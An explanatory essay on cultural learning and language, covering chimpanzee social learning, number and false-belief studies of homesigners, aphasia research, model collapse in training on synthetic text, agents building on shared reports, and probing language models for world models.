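van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, tested 66 chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia. To get peanuts from a machine, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. In three months none of them worked this out. The researchers then trained one female in each of the two groups, and 14 others learned the skill during 39 two-hour sessions. All 14 had watched a successful chimpanzee at least nine times. Watching was no guarantee,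 since a chimpanzee called Renate saw 406 successes and never learned. Thieves also took many of the recordings from the first three months, so part of the evidence for the chimpanzees' failure rests on the researchers' own observations.

Neither study involved anything like language, so just by being near another animal that has a behaviour, an animal can acquire it even when it probably couldn't invent it. But in both cases people invented the behaviour, designed the task and trained the first animal. No bee or chimpanzee improved on what it learned, so the studies show at most one step of accumulation. Chimpanzees' social learning also has limits. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that four chimpanzees at the same sanctuary failed to learn how to make and use sharp stone tools from human demonstrators.

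Edwin van Leeuwen, quoted in Utrecht University's *Chimpanzees are able to learn from their conspecifics what they cannot innovate*, points out that people readily copy behaviour that seems to have no purpose, while chimpanzees mostly don't. The cassava recipe depends on this habit, because a cook who copied only the steps with a visible benefit would leave cyanide in the food.

### Human culture as open-ended

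Morgan and Feldman (2024), in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, accept that animal cultures also accumulate changes and can pass them on accurately. Thomas Morgan, who led the stone-tool experiment, now argues that human culture is distinctive because it can keep changing indefinitely, while animal cultures eventually reach a limit.

In *What makes human culture unique?* (ASU News, 2024), Morgan describes how a new leafcutter ant queen starts her colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus. Inherited changes have accumulated over millions of years, making the fungus genetically different from its wild relatives, but the ants are still farming fungus. Morgan contrasts this with making his sons' breakfast, which has subgoals such as getting out the bowls and cooking the food, each with its own steps. If other animals can't plan long sequences like this,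 their cultures can't come to include them, however well the animals copy each other.

Morgan and Feldman's hypothesis weakens one argument for the human claim, because if what people can think of limits their culture, better communication alone would not give chimpanzees a human culture. The claim could still be true, since people may need language to pass on long procedures, and Morgan's own experiment shows that speech helps with even a short one. OECS lists other abilities that open-ended culture may require, such as setting new goals, combining ideas and reasoning by analogy. Language could transmit the results of these abilities whether or not the abilities themselves depend on it.

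### Agents that read one another's work

Researchers have a new way to study the ratchet in language models, which can read and write and can be run for many generations in a day. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) gave teams of language-model agents an archive where they could post research reports and look up other teams' reports. The agents tried to find better ways of instructing a small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, to solve 500 mathematics problems.

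The small model solved about 70% of the problems without help. A team that could build on its own earlier reports raised this to about 78%, and three teams sharing their reports reached almost 80%, and did so sooner. With 500 problems, chance can move a score near 78% by three or four points, so sharing between teams may not have improved the final score. The agents also kept whichever method scored best, which favours methods that did well by luck. The study gives stronger evidence that agents can build on written reports than that several teams get further than one.

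Skill files are a more practical form of inherited knowledge. A skill file contains written instructions for a type of task, such as filling in a particular form, which an agent loads into its context when needed. *SkillsBench* (Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on more than 80 tasks without skill files, with files that people had prepared, and with files that the agents wrote themselves. The files prepared by people raised the average success rate by 16.2 percentage points. The gain was 51.9 points in healthcare but only 4.5 in software engineering, which is already well covered in models' training data. The files made results worse on 16 tasks.

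The files that the agents wrote for themselves gave no benefit on average. This is limited evidence about machine culture, because the agents wrote the files before attempting the task and so had no experience of it to pass on. A fairer comparison with Tessler and colleagues' players would let an agent try the task first and then write advice for the next one. The experiment does show that the models of early 2026 still lacked practical knowledge that people could give them in a few pages, which gives some support to the claim about machines.

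Agents that do write notes after trying a task can still lose them. Qizheng Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Context Engineering*, describe an agent that rewrote its whole set of notes after each step. By step 60 the notes had grown to 18,282 tokens, and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed them to 122 tokens, and accuracy dropped to 57.1%, below the 63.7% it had scored with no notes. The researchers' solution was to make small additions and corrections to a list instead of rewriting it. Most edits by Tessler and colleagues' players were also additions to an existing text, though no one had told them to work this way.

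Text passed from model to model can also drift when nothing checks it. In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez and colleagues, 2025), each model in a chain rephrased, continued or took inspiration from the previous model's text. Properties such as how positive or toxic the text was moved towards levels that depended on the model, whatever the starting text. The drift was stronger when the instructions left more freedom. Testing a single response would not reveal this.

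Chains do better when versions must pass a test to be kept. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang and colleagues started with a simple coding agent and had it modify its own program. They tested each new version on programming problems and saved the working ones in an archive, from which they chose the parents of later versions. The best agent's score on a set of real software problems rose from 20% to 50%. The language model inside the agent never changed, so the improvement came entirely from the tools and procedures around it. Human culture is similar, since people today have much the same brains as the first farmers. Agents improved much less when the researchers kept only the latest version, because some useful changes came from versions that had not scored best at the time.

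Here the agents inherited program code, which they could check by running it, and an automatic test measured every change. Most of what people pass on is harder to test. A report in AgentRxiv, for instance, may sound convincing even if it describes a method inaccurately.

### Training on text that models wrote

The agents described so far pass on knowledge through the context or through code. Model-written text can also enter the next model's training data, which matters more as such text spreads over the internet. If models learn mainly from other models, accumulated knowledge could be lost from one generation to the next.

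Suppose one text in 1,000 mentions a rare fact, and a new model learns from 1,000 texts that the previous model wrote. The chance that none of them mentions the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. A model that has never seen the fact can't write about it, so every later model will lack it too. Rare facts disappear this way while common ones survive, even if no model makes a mistake. Real models also make mistakes, which the next model learns.

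In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model from Meta on Wikipedia articles, had it write a replacement set of texts, fine-tuned the next version on those, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this degradation *model collapse*.

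In the main experiment, though, each generation's text replaced the previous data completely. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, asked what happens when model-written text accumulates alongside the original human text. The simplest case is a model that only estimates an average. Let v be its expected squared error after one batch of real data. If every generation learns only from a new batch that the previous one produced, each batch adds its own random error, and after n generations the expected squared error is

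n × v

If every generation instead learns from all the batches so far, the newest one makes up only 1/n of the data. Its random error shifts the estimate by 1/n as much, which adds 1/n² as much squared error. The total is

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × v

| Generations | Error if new text replaces old | Error if new text joins old |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 v | 1.00 v |
| 2 | 2.00 v | 1.25 v |
| 5 | 5.00 v | 1.46 v |
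| 10 | 10.00 v | 1.55 v |

The second total never exceeds about 1.64v, however many generations follow. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same limit for a standard statistical model. In experiments with small language models, the error also stayed roughly stable when the original data remained. The difference resembles the one between Morgan's toolmakers, who learned only from the person before them, and a society with a library.

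*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) shows in a mathematical model that even 1% of poor synthetic data can stop a learner from improving as its training set grows. This is compatible with error staying stable over generations, because stable error means that models don't get worse, not that they keep improving with more data. Neither setting includes a way to remove the bad text.

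Developers filter the machine-written text they train models on. Microsoft's phi-4 (2024) was trained on a large amount of synthetic text, much of it written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, and beat GPT-4o on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. Its developers based many of the texts on human-written passages, tested the code by running it, and kept answers on which several attempts agreed. Yunzhen Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, found that even an imperfect checker can prevent model collapse if it picks the better of several outputs.

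Such filtering has the same role as N in Henrich's formula, where a group can tolerate poor copying as long as it picks out its best member each time. In mathematics and code, a computer can easily pick out the best attempts. Machines learning to hunt seals would have to test their methods on real seals, and machines giving advice about preparing cassava might have to wait years to find out which recipe had been safe.

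## Whether human thought depends on language

The people who made stone tools and opened puzzle boxes in these experiments all had a language already. So the experiments can show how much language helps people teach one another, but not whether human intelligence depends on it. Better evidence on that question comes from people who have lost their language or never had a full one.

Language lets people learn from others' experience, as when the postman hears about the dog. It may also help him think, as when he counts the houses before the green gate or mutters "not that one" as he gets there. These two roles are easy to confuse, but the claim about humans concerns the first. A person could learn nearly everything by being told and still think without words.

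### Words as inherited ideas

Lupyan and colleagues argue that learning a language is itself a way of learning from others. Their argument has three premises:

1. Words are compact abstractions. "Nine" stands for any nine things, and it is easier to remember and reason with than the things themselves.
2. Words are the product of many minds. A vocabulary contains thousands of distinctions that earlier speakers found useful and handed down.
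3. Whoever learns the language inherits these abstractions. A child who has learned the number words, for example, can combine them in new ways.

They conclude that human achievements owe less to the power of individual minds than to the support of language and the rest of culture.

This argument differs from Park's because the word "nine" doesn't describe anyone's experience or by itself change the value of any action. It is second-hand only in that other people worked out the idea. So if Lupyan and colleagues are right, the human claim could be true even if the carrying claim is false.

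The first premise has support from researchers who reject much of the rest. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review evidence that vocabularies are efficient. For example, languages group relatives in different ways, but a real set of kinship terms usually can't be made much simpler without becoming less informative. The second premise is hard to dispute, since nobody invents a whole vocabulary. The third is the controversial one, because a child might form the idea of nine before learning what to call it.

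### Exact numbers without number words

Researchers can test the third premise by studying people whose languages lack the relevant words. The Pirahã and Mundurukú peoples of the Brazilian Amazon speak languages without exact words for larger numbers. Adults there can estimate quantities about as well as educated Europeans and Americans, but often fail when they have to reproduce an exact number from memory. They may fail because they lack the words, or because exact numbers matter less in their daily lives.

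Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues (2011), in *Number without a language model*, separated these explanations by testing four deaf adults in Nicaragua, where exact numbers matter a great deal. The four could not hear Spanish, had never learned a sign language, and communicated with their families through their own gestures, which researchers call *homesign*. They had jobs, and all four could recognise coins and notes and compare their values.

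The researchers showed the homesigners cards with different numbers of items and asked how many there were. They were always right for up to three items, but for larger sets they were right only 44% of the time, even with no time limit. When they had to produce as many objects as the experimenter had presented, they succeeded 33% of the time for more than three objects, compared with 91% for four hearing Nicaraguans who had not been to school and 94% for two deaf users of American Sign Language. Neither deafness nor lack of schooling can explain the homesigners' difficulty. The homesigners' answers were usually close, as when one of them, retelling a cartoon about ten sheep, held up nine fingers.

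The homesigners did understand that a set has an exact number. The experimenter put objects in a box, showed the number on her fingers, and then either changed the number or did something irrelevant, such as stirring the objects. When the number stayed the same, the homesigners repeated her gesture 97% of the time. When it changed, they always changed the gesture, nearly always in the right direction. They lacked a reliable way to work out the new number, which counting provides. They could have solved some of the matching tasks by placing each of their objects next to one of the experimenter's, but they didn't think of it.

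A deaf boy known as IC did much better. Hyde, Winkler-Rhoades and colleagues tested him at 13, shortly after he had moved from a small African country to the United States (*Spatial and numerical abilities without a complete natural language*, 2011). He had lost his hearing as a baby, spent one year at an ordinary school, and received an hour of sign language teaching a day from the age of ten. His language was still very limited, but he handled exact numbers well. He showed numbers on his fingers in a consistent way, holding up all ten and then one or two more for 11 and 12.

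Hyde and colleagues concluded that a person can benefit from number words without having a complete language. IC had something like an ordered list of numbers, which the Nicaraguan adults apparently lacked. Together, these results suggest that exact arithmetic depends on a particular cultural invention, which a child can learn with a little teaching. Fedorenko and colleagues add that the symbols need not be words, since the digit 9 works as well as "nine". That weakens the case for language as a tool of thought, but a child still has to learn the digits from someone.

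### Other people's beliefs

Most children understand by around the age of four or five that another person can believe something false, which psychologists treat as a milestone in reasoning about other minds. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, tested whether four homesigning adults in Nicaragua had reached this milestone just by watching people all their lives.

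The tests needed almost no language. In one, the participant saw plates of one, two and four biscuits, chose the plate of four, and discovered that those biscuits were fake. The participant then earned money for correctly predicting which plate a newcomer would choose. Someone who understands false beliefs should predict the plate of four. In the other test, a matchbox turned out to contain a key, and the participant had to predict whether a newcomer would pair the box with something to light or something to unlock.

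A comparison test was also run that did not involve beliefs. The experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck, swapped the duck for a truck while the picture developed face down, and asked what the picture would show.

| Test | Homesigners | Early users of Nicaraguan Sign Language | Hearing adults with little or no schooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the duck | 4 of 4 | All | All |
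| Fake biscuits | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Matchbox with a key | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

The homesigners could tell that a picture was out of date, so trouble with outdated information doesn't explain why they failed the biscuit test. But the groups are very small, and many people with a language also failed. If homesigners were as likely to pass as people with a language, all four would still fail about one time in nine.

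The result is more convincing alongside other studies. Gagne and Coppola report that deaf children who start learning a sign language later also come to understand false beliefs later. Deaf pupils in Nicaragua created Nicaraguan Sign Language after a school for them expanded in the late 1970s. The first group of signers used fewer verbs about mental states and passed fewer false-belief tests than the younger group who learned the language from them.

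### Finding things in space

In a study from Istanbul, language seemed to help even with remembering which shelf something was on. *Spatial language facilitates spatial cognition* (Gentner, Özyürek and colleagues, 2013) compared 13 deaf children who used homesign with 13 hearing children who had similar scores on another spatial test. Each child saw which card in a small three-tiered box was the "winner" and then had to find the winner in the same position in a second box. The experimenter never used words such as "top" or "middle".

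The hearing children chose correctly 64% of the time and the homesigners 42%, when guessing would give 33%. The homesigners were on average eight months older, and they were worse at remembering where the winner had been in the first box. In a related experiment, five homesigning children hardly ever showed the position of one object relative to another in their gestures.

These children lacked more than words for positions, so the difference could have another cause. An earlier experiment is more informative because the researchers controlled which words the children heard. Preschoolers who could hear did better at the same game when the experimenter said the card was going "at the top". They still did better a few days later, when nobody used the words.

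IC had a different problem, which was combining two clues to find a hidden object. In a standard test, the experimenter hides an object in a corner of a rectangular room, then blindfolds the participant and turns them around. The shape of the room narrows the search to two opposite corners, and a coloured wall shows which is right. Adults usually combine the two clues, while young children often use only the shape. IC did very well when he needed only one clue and very badly when he needed both. Yet his family reported that he had no difficulty finding his way around a city.

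Adults also make the young children's mistake if they have to do a verbal task at the same time. This is evidence that language helps people think, apart from helping them learn from others, because these adults have already learned whatever other people could teach them about rooms and walls. The result doesn't show that words are necessary, since Hyde and colleagues note that young children can combine the clues in other conditions, such as in a room of a different size.

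Growing up without a language removes both of its roles. Homesigners have no word for "nine", and they have also missed thousands of explanations, stories and answers to questions. The loss may even affect abilities that don't seem to need words. *Delayed First Language Exposure Negatively Impacts Representation of Small Quantities* reports that deaf and hard-of-hearing children who were exposed to language late did worse with sets of one to three objects, which even fish and horses can tell apart. The Nicaraguan adults handled such small sets almost perfectly, so children may eventually catch up.

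The claim about humans doesn't depend on which role is responsible, because both the words and the explanations come from other people. It is harder to say how much of human intelligence remains without them. IC scored within the average range on most standard tests of perceptual reasoning. Homesigners hold jobs, make friends and find their way around. But they also learn from others by watching and gesturing, so they don't show that people can reach human-level intelligence alone.

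### People who lose their language

Fedorenko and colleagues make the best-known case against language as a tool for thought, starting with brain scans. When people listen, read, speak, write or sign, they use a connected set of areas, mostly in the left hemisphere, that respond more strongly to sentences than to lists of words and more strongly to words than to nonsense. The researchers locate this *language network* in each person by comparing brain activity during language with activity during a similar task without it. They then measure the same areas while the person does something else.

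The language network hardly responds when people do arithmetic, solve logic problems, read computer code or think about what someone else believes. Other networks handle these tasks. One responds to many kinds of difficult problem, and another responds to reasoning about other people's minds.

Brain scans can't show whether an area is necessary for a task, so the second part of the argument concerns severe *aphasia*, the loss of language after brain damage. Some people who can no longer understand or produce sentences can still do algebra, plan, reason about causes and infer what another person thinks. In an example from The New York Times (2024), people with aphasia see that 123 becomes 321 and work out that 456 should become 654. Kean, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence from formal logical reasoning*, extended the argument to formal logic using both brain scans and tests of people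 with severe aphasia. They concluded that people do not reason in natural language.

Conversely, some people with Down syndrome or Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability but a nearly typical command of words and grammar. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is neither necessary nor sufficient for any form of thought that researchers have tested.

Lupyan and colleagues reply that a separation in the adult brain doesn't show that the abilities developed separately. Processing sounds and grammar may become a specialised skill through years of practice, while the rest of the mind keeps using what it gained from language. They compare this with language models, in which researchers have found specialised circuits for grammar. A model may use different circuits to diagnose a patient, but that doesn't mean it could have learned to do so without language.

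The false-belief results fit this reply well. People who lose their language as adults can usually still reason about other people's beliefs, but none of Gagne and Coppola's four homesigners passed the tests. If both results hold up in larger groups, language helps people acquire this ability, but they can keep it after losing language. Lupyan and colleagues suggest that language helps because people learn what others are thinking mainly by being told.

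Lupyan and colleagues also cite studies in which people with aphasia did worse on reasoning tests that use no words, or struggled to see that cherries and bricks are alike in colour. This evidence is weaker because the language areas lie close to areas that people use for reasoning, and a stroke can damage both. One person who reasons normally with almost no language is enough to show that an adult can reason without it, however many others have difficulties.

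Their reply shows that evidence from aphasia can't settle how people acquired their abilities, but it doesn't prove that language was essential to acquiring them. Fedorenko and colleagues point out that people who grew up without language can still learn mathematics and reason about causes, though with some delays. They also note that language and reasoning already use separate brain areas in young children. But the children in those studies were about four or older and had been listening to people for years.

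The evidence that the two networks are separate is also less settled than the evidence from aphasia. *Neural basis of linguistic factors involved in thought* reports that a reasoning task activated left-hemisphere language areas in people who had signed from birth. This activity does not prove that the signers needed those areas for reasoning, and neighbouring networks are easy to confuse in a scan. *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, Watumull's reply to Fedorenko and colleagues, goes much further and argues that language creates thoughts, mainly for communicating with oneself. His argument rests on aesthetics and linguistic theory, and it is hard to reconcile with the fact that people can do algebra after losing their language.

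This dispute has little effect on the claim about humans. A person with aphasia who can still do algebra almost certainly learned it from teachers and textbooks. Fedorenko and colleagues reject the view that thought depends on language, but they call language a powerful tool for passing on cultural knowledge and a critical source of information about the world. Park's argument relies on language's role in passing on knowledge.

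### Minds before language

Other researchers doubt that language comes first. Tenenbaum (2026), a cognitive scientist at MIT, argues in *Language Is Not All You Need* that intelligence starts with the ability to model a changing world and choose actions that are likely to achieve a goal. Infants do this before they can talk, and mice do it with brains about a thousandth the size of a human's. Tenenbaum thinks children learn language so quickly partly because they already have such models.

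He and his colleagues tested how a description might affect a mind of this kind. In an earlier experiment, people had looked at pictures of red and yellow blocks stacked on a table and judged whether mostly red or mostly yellow blocks would fall off if someone bumped it. This time, the researchers gave people only a verbal description, such as a few tall red stacks near the middle of the table. They also had a language model translate each description into a program that simulated the table and the bump. The simulations predicted people's judgements almost as well as simulations had in the experiment with pictures.

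In this account, the listener learns from the words which situation to imagine, then uses their own model of the world to predict what will happen. The description had much the same effect as the picture, which is consistent with the claim that language can carry experience from one person to another, but it did so only because the listeners already knew how things fall.

Some kinds of reasoning may still require more than infants and animals have. Carey (2023) argues in *Do nonlinguistic creatures deploy mental symbols for logical connectives in reasoning?* that there is no good evidence that creatures without language use mental symbols for ideas such as "or" and "not". The logical abilities of people with aphasia are consistent with this, since they had language for most of their lives. But abstract comparisons may not require a full language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal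 Model?* (2026) describes chimpanzees that had learned to use tokens but had no language training. They did as well as a chimpanzee who had been taught a language-like system at judging whether two relations were the same, such as whether two pairs both consisted of matching objects. However, the tokens came from people, so even these chimpanzees were using a tool that someone else had invented.

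Tenenbaum still gives language a large role. He calls it "a superpower, but still a tool", and says that children learn faster when they can read what earlier generations knew. *Language and Thought* (2025) contrasts views of this kind with the idea that language made human minds special. Tomasello, for instance, thinks human minds are special mainly because people can share goals and attention with one another. If he is right, language is a result of that ability. People could still depend on language today, just as they depend on cooking even though their ancestors had to be clever enough to invent it.

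### Sutton's squirrel

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who won the 2024 Turing Award, gives language a much smaller role. In a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he called language "a small veneer on the surface" and said that someone who understood a squirrel would be "almost all the way there to understanding human intelligence".

Sutton's reason is that people are animals first. In his view, animals learn in two basic ways, by predicting what will happen and by trying things to see what works. Nobody gives an infant examples of the right way to move its eyes or wave its arms. School does provide examples of correct behaviour, but it comes late in childhood, and other animals learn without it. Patel, citing Henrich, objected that nobody could work out alone how to hunt seals in the Arctic. Sutton agreed, but said learning from others was a small addition to trial and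 error.

Sutton's denial that imitation is a basic kind of animal learning is doubtful, given the chimpanzees that learned to use a peanut machine only after watching others. But his theory could account for them, because a learner can observe another animal's success and learn to predict what follows from it. Similarly, the postman experiences the conversation with his colleague firsthand. A learner of Sutton's kind could discover that warnings predict bites and act accordingly, without any special mechanism for learning from words.

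The remaining disagreement is largely about what "small" means. Sutton is measuring how much a scientist would have to explain about how a mind works, and a squirrel's ability to see, move, remember and pursue goals may well be most of that. Park asks why people can do things that no other animal can. A small change in how a mind learns can have large effects when those effects build up over generations, as the effects of better teaching do in Henrich's model.

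The Nicaraguan homesigners had a lifetime of trial and error but very little language. If language added little to thought, they should have lacked few abilities. They could earn a living and handle money, which shows how much people can do without a conventional language. But they could not reliably match the number of objects in a set larger than three, although they lived among people who did so every day. Someone who had to start from that ability alone would be unable to work out most of mathematics.

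## What language models learn by predicting people's text

A language model that learns only from text is in the opposite position to the Nicaraguan homesigners. It learns from more text than anyone could read in many lifetimes, but it has no first-hand experience of anything the text describes. Whatever it knows about dogs, gates and postmen comes from people's descriptions, so its abilities show how much a learner can get second-hand.

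### Guessing the last line

During pretraining, the model sees the beginning of a text and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens can be whole words or parts of them. As Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, explain, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". Training adjusts the weights to reduce the average penalty

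L = −(1/N) × Σ log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

Here N is the number of tokens, and P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty for one token is zero if the model gave it a probability of 1, one bit for a probability of 1/2, and two bits for 1/4.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has used the end of a detective story to explain why predicting text can teach a model more than word patterns. Suppose the story ends with "The murderer was the cook", and three models have to predict the last word.

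| What the model has learned | Probability of "cook" | Penalty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which words often follow "the" | 0.001 | 10.0 |
| That the story has four suspects | 0.25 | 2.0 |
| What the clues imply | 0.9 | 0.15 |

When a model predicts the culprit's name in a detective story, knowing the suspects brings most of the improvement, and solving the crime adds a little more. After the easy gains, the model can only reduce its prediction error further by working out what happened in the story. Lupyan and colleagues similarly argue that learning that "morning" often follows "Good" takes little more than counting, while predicting well across recipes, scientific findings and accounts of people's feelings requires a model of what those texts describe.

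To solve the crime in a detective story, a reader has to remember who was where and who had the knife. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that language models with fewer than a billion weights keep track of people and things in natural stories better than human readers do.

### What people say and what happens

Sutton denies that learning to predict people's text is learning about the world. In his interview with Patel, he said language models "have the ability to predict what a person would say." He thinks a world model has to predict what will happen.

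When people report accurately, predicting what they will write gives the same answer as predicting what happened. If a lab report begins "We left the ice in a warm room overnight", the writer will go on to say that the ice melted, because it did. A model can't reliably predict such reports without learning how ice behaves.

When people are mistaken or leave things out, predicting what they write differs from predicting what happens. Suppose that 30 of 100 attempts at a difficult experiment succeed, and that laboratories write up 27 of the 30 successes but only 7 of the 70 failures. A model that predicted lab reports perfectly would assign a 79% probability to success, since 27 of the 34 reports describe one, but a scientist about to try the experiment has only a 30% chance.

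A language model won't necessarily give the scientist the wrong answer. People also write about unpublished failures, and a model that has read enough of that writing could give lower odds when asked. Sutton is right that the training objective rewards predicting the report, but the model may still learn something about the experiment.

Researchers can test this by asking language models to predict the results of actions. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes WebDreamer, a program that uses a web browser. Before clicking, it has a language model describe what each possible click would lead to, then chooses the best one. It did substantially better than programs that acted without looking ahead. A website's response to a click is something that happens, so Sutton's claim is too strong as stated.

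The same survey reports that errors build up as predictions get longer. If a model predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and every later step depends on it, a ten-step prediction will be right about 60% of the time and a fifty-step prediction about 8%. An agent that checks the real page after every click avoids most of this buildup.

According to Neuroscience News' *How AI “Brain States” Decode Reality*, researchers found patterns inside language models that separate impossible events from improbable ones. When people were evenly split over whether an event was impossible or just improbable, the models gave each answer a probability of roughly 50%. This agreement might come from knowledge of the world, but a system that only predicted people's opinions would show it too.

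Sutton also complained that a language model doesn't learn when its prediction fails. Patel replied that models often notice a mistake while working on a problem and change their approach. Both are right, since a model can change its answer within its context while its weights stay the same.

### A street map learned from taxi rides

Researchers can more easily see what a predictor has learned when its training data come from a small world they know completely. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, studied a network trained only on taxi routes through Manhattan. It never saw a map. Each route listed the starting point, the destination and every turn on the way, such as "north, north-west, east", and the network learned to predict the next turn.

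The network came from an older study, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which found that nearly all the turns such networks predicted were legal. But the map that their predictions implied had streets running in impossible directions and crossing over other streets. The networks also failed when detours forced them off their route.

Vafa and colleagues pointed out that making legal moves is a weak test of understanding. They imagined a version of Connect 4 with seven columns of 1,000 rows each, in which the players continue until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random would make a legal move in more than 99% of positions without using any information about the board.

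Beckmann and colleagues used *probes*, simple formulas fitted to a network's internal activity to read a fact from it. Their probes identified the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the researchers also changed the network's internal code for the taxi's position in the middle of a ride to that of another intersection next to the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the network then chose the right turn for the new position. It chose that turn in 8% of tests when they inserted the code for a random intersection instead, and never when they left the code unchanged.

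The network therefore had a good map and used it, but it made errors because it sometimes lost track of the taxi's position. It stored more than 4,500 intersections in overlapping codes. When a taxi had made many turns and was still far from its destination, the signal for its true position weakened, and the code for another intersection could take over. Such cases made up only 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the older study's test. When the researchers strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides that reached their destination despite forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%.

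Two networks that had learned from more efficient routes did much worse.

| Routes in the training data | Intersections that probes could identify reliably | Streets that probes recovered | Rides that arrived despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 12.7% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| Roughly shortest routes | 17.1% | 12.2% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99.6% | 89.2% | 63.1% |

The network in the first row was smaller, but the other two were the same size, so the routes probably explain most of the difference between those two. The 2024 conclusion that the map was incoherent still looks right for the networks that learned from efficient routes. The shortest routes pass few dead ends and include few wrong turns, and a network can often guess the next turn from the direction of travel. If the same applies to text, a model may learn more from writing that records false starts than from polished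 accounts of what worked, which are far more common in published writing.

### Orbits and board games

Accurate prediction can also leave a network without the laws behind its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the positions of planets in ten million simulated solar systems. It predicted their orbits almost perfectly. The researchers then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet, and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Newton's law is

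F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. The formula they found differed for each of five sets of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which the distance to the sun makes no difference at all.

Johannes Kepler fitted ellipses to the planets' paths and could predict their orbits decades before Newton explained them. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) suspected that the network had been stuck at a similar stage for practical reasons. It received each coordinate as one of 7,000 initially unrelated labels, so it had to learn, for example, that label 3,000 was next to label 3,001. It never learned this well enough to work out distances.

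Liu and colleagues gave a similar network ordinary numbers instead of labels, and added small errors to its training data so that it would learn to recover from its own. It then fitted ellipses, as Kepler had. When they also limited its input to the most recent positions, it came to represent Newton's forces. A network given a long record of a planet's path can continue the curve, while one given only the latest positions has to infer the forces on the planet. But the researchers knew from physics that recent positions are enough, so this limit gave the network a hint it had not found in the data.

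The best-known older result comes from the board game Othello. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves and found that they could read the state of the board from its internal activity. The network could also predict legal moves for positions that can't arise in a real game, so it could not have memorised those moves.

Vafa's 2025 experiments make the Othello result look less general. The researchers fine-tuned networks on small invented tasks and measured how often each gave the same answer for two lists of moves that led to the same board. A transformer, the design behind today's language models, scored 0.70 after training on 20 million games and 0.71 without that training. Four other designs scored higher after training on the games, but all five became worse at telling different boards apart. The networks tended to treat boards alike when the same moves were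 legal on them. The legal moves are enough to predict the next move but not to answer other questions, such as which player has more discs.

Beckmann and colleagues found the same kind of grouping in the taxi network, where intersections with the same legal turns had similar codes. The grouping helped there, because a network that confused two such intersections would still make a legal turn. The network learned the groups early in training and learned to distinguish the individual intersections later. So a model that has learned only which moves are legal may be partway to learning the map.

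### Places and dates in language models

In 2024, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark tested whether Llama-2, a language model that Meta had trained on text, contained knowledge of the real world. They used probes to estimate the locations of about 40,000 places and the years in which about 38,000 historical figures died, based only on the model's response to each name. They measured accuracy with R², the share of the variation that an estimate accounts for, where 1 is perfect. It was 0.88 to 0.91 for location and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death.

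Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tried the same thing with static word vectors, which are much simpler. A static word vector is a list of numbers, here 300, that summarises which words tend to appear near a given word. It is the same in every sentence, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" and "a sharp suit". Predictions from the average of the vectors of the words in a name had an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for location and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death.

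Vectors made for whole Wikipedia entries, which don't confuse two towns of the same name, did better still. They matched a Llama-2 model with seven billion weights on year of death. On location they scored 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for Llama-2, and their typical error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 758 for Llama-2.

Word associations can reveal locations because people write differently about different places. Names of places further east had vectors closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while western ones were closer to the names of American universities. Much of Llama-2's advantage over the word vectors came from putting places in the right country. Within a country, it ordered places from north to south better than the word vectors did, but still poorly. When Barenholtz left out a whole continent while fitting the probe, no method could locate the places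 on it, although a true map should have made this possible.

Barenholtz concludes that a successful probe isn't enough to show that a language model has a world model, not that language models lack one. The experiment in which the taxi jumped to a new position is stronger evidence, because it shows the network using what it had stored. The word vectors do, however, support the claim that text carries knowledge of the world. If a simple record of which words appear together can place a town within a few thousand kilometres, people's writing contains a great deal about the world that nobody set out to teach.

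### Models as cultural technologies

Some researchers accept that models absorb what people know but think it is a mistake to compare them with a person who is learning. In 2023, the psychologists Eunice Yiu, Eliza Kosoy and Alison Gopnik argued that language models are cultural technologies, like writing, print and libraries. Such technologies pass on what people have found out, along with their mistakes. Discovering new things takes other abilities, such as perception and experiment, which check beliefs against the world.

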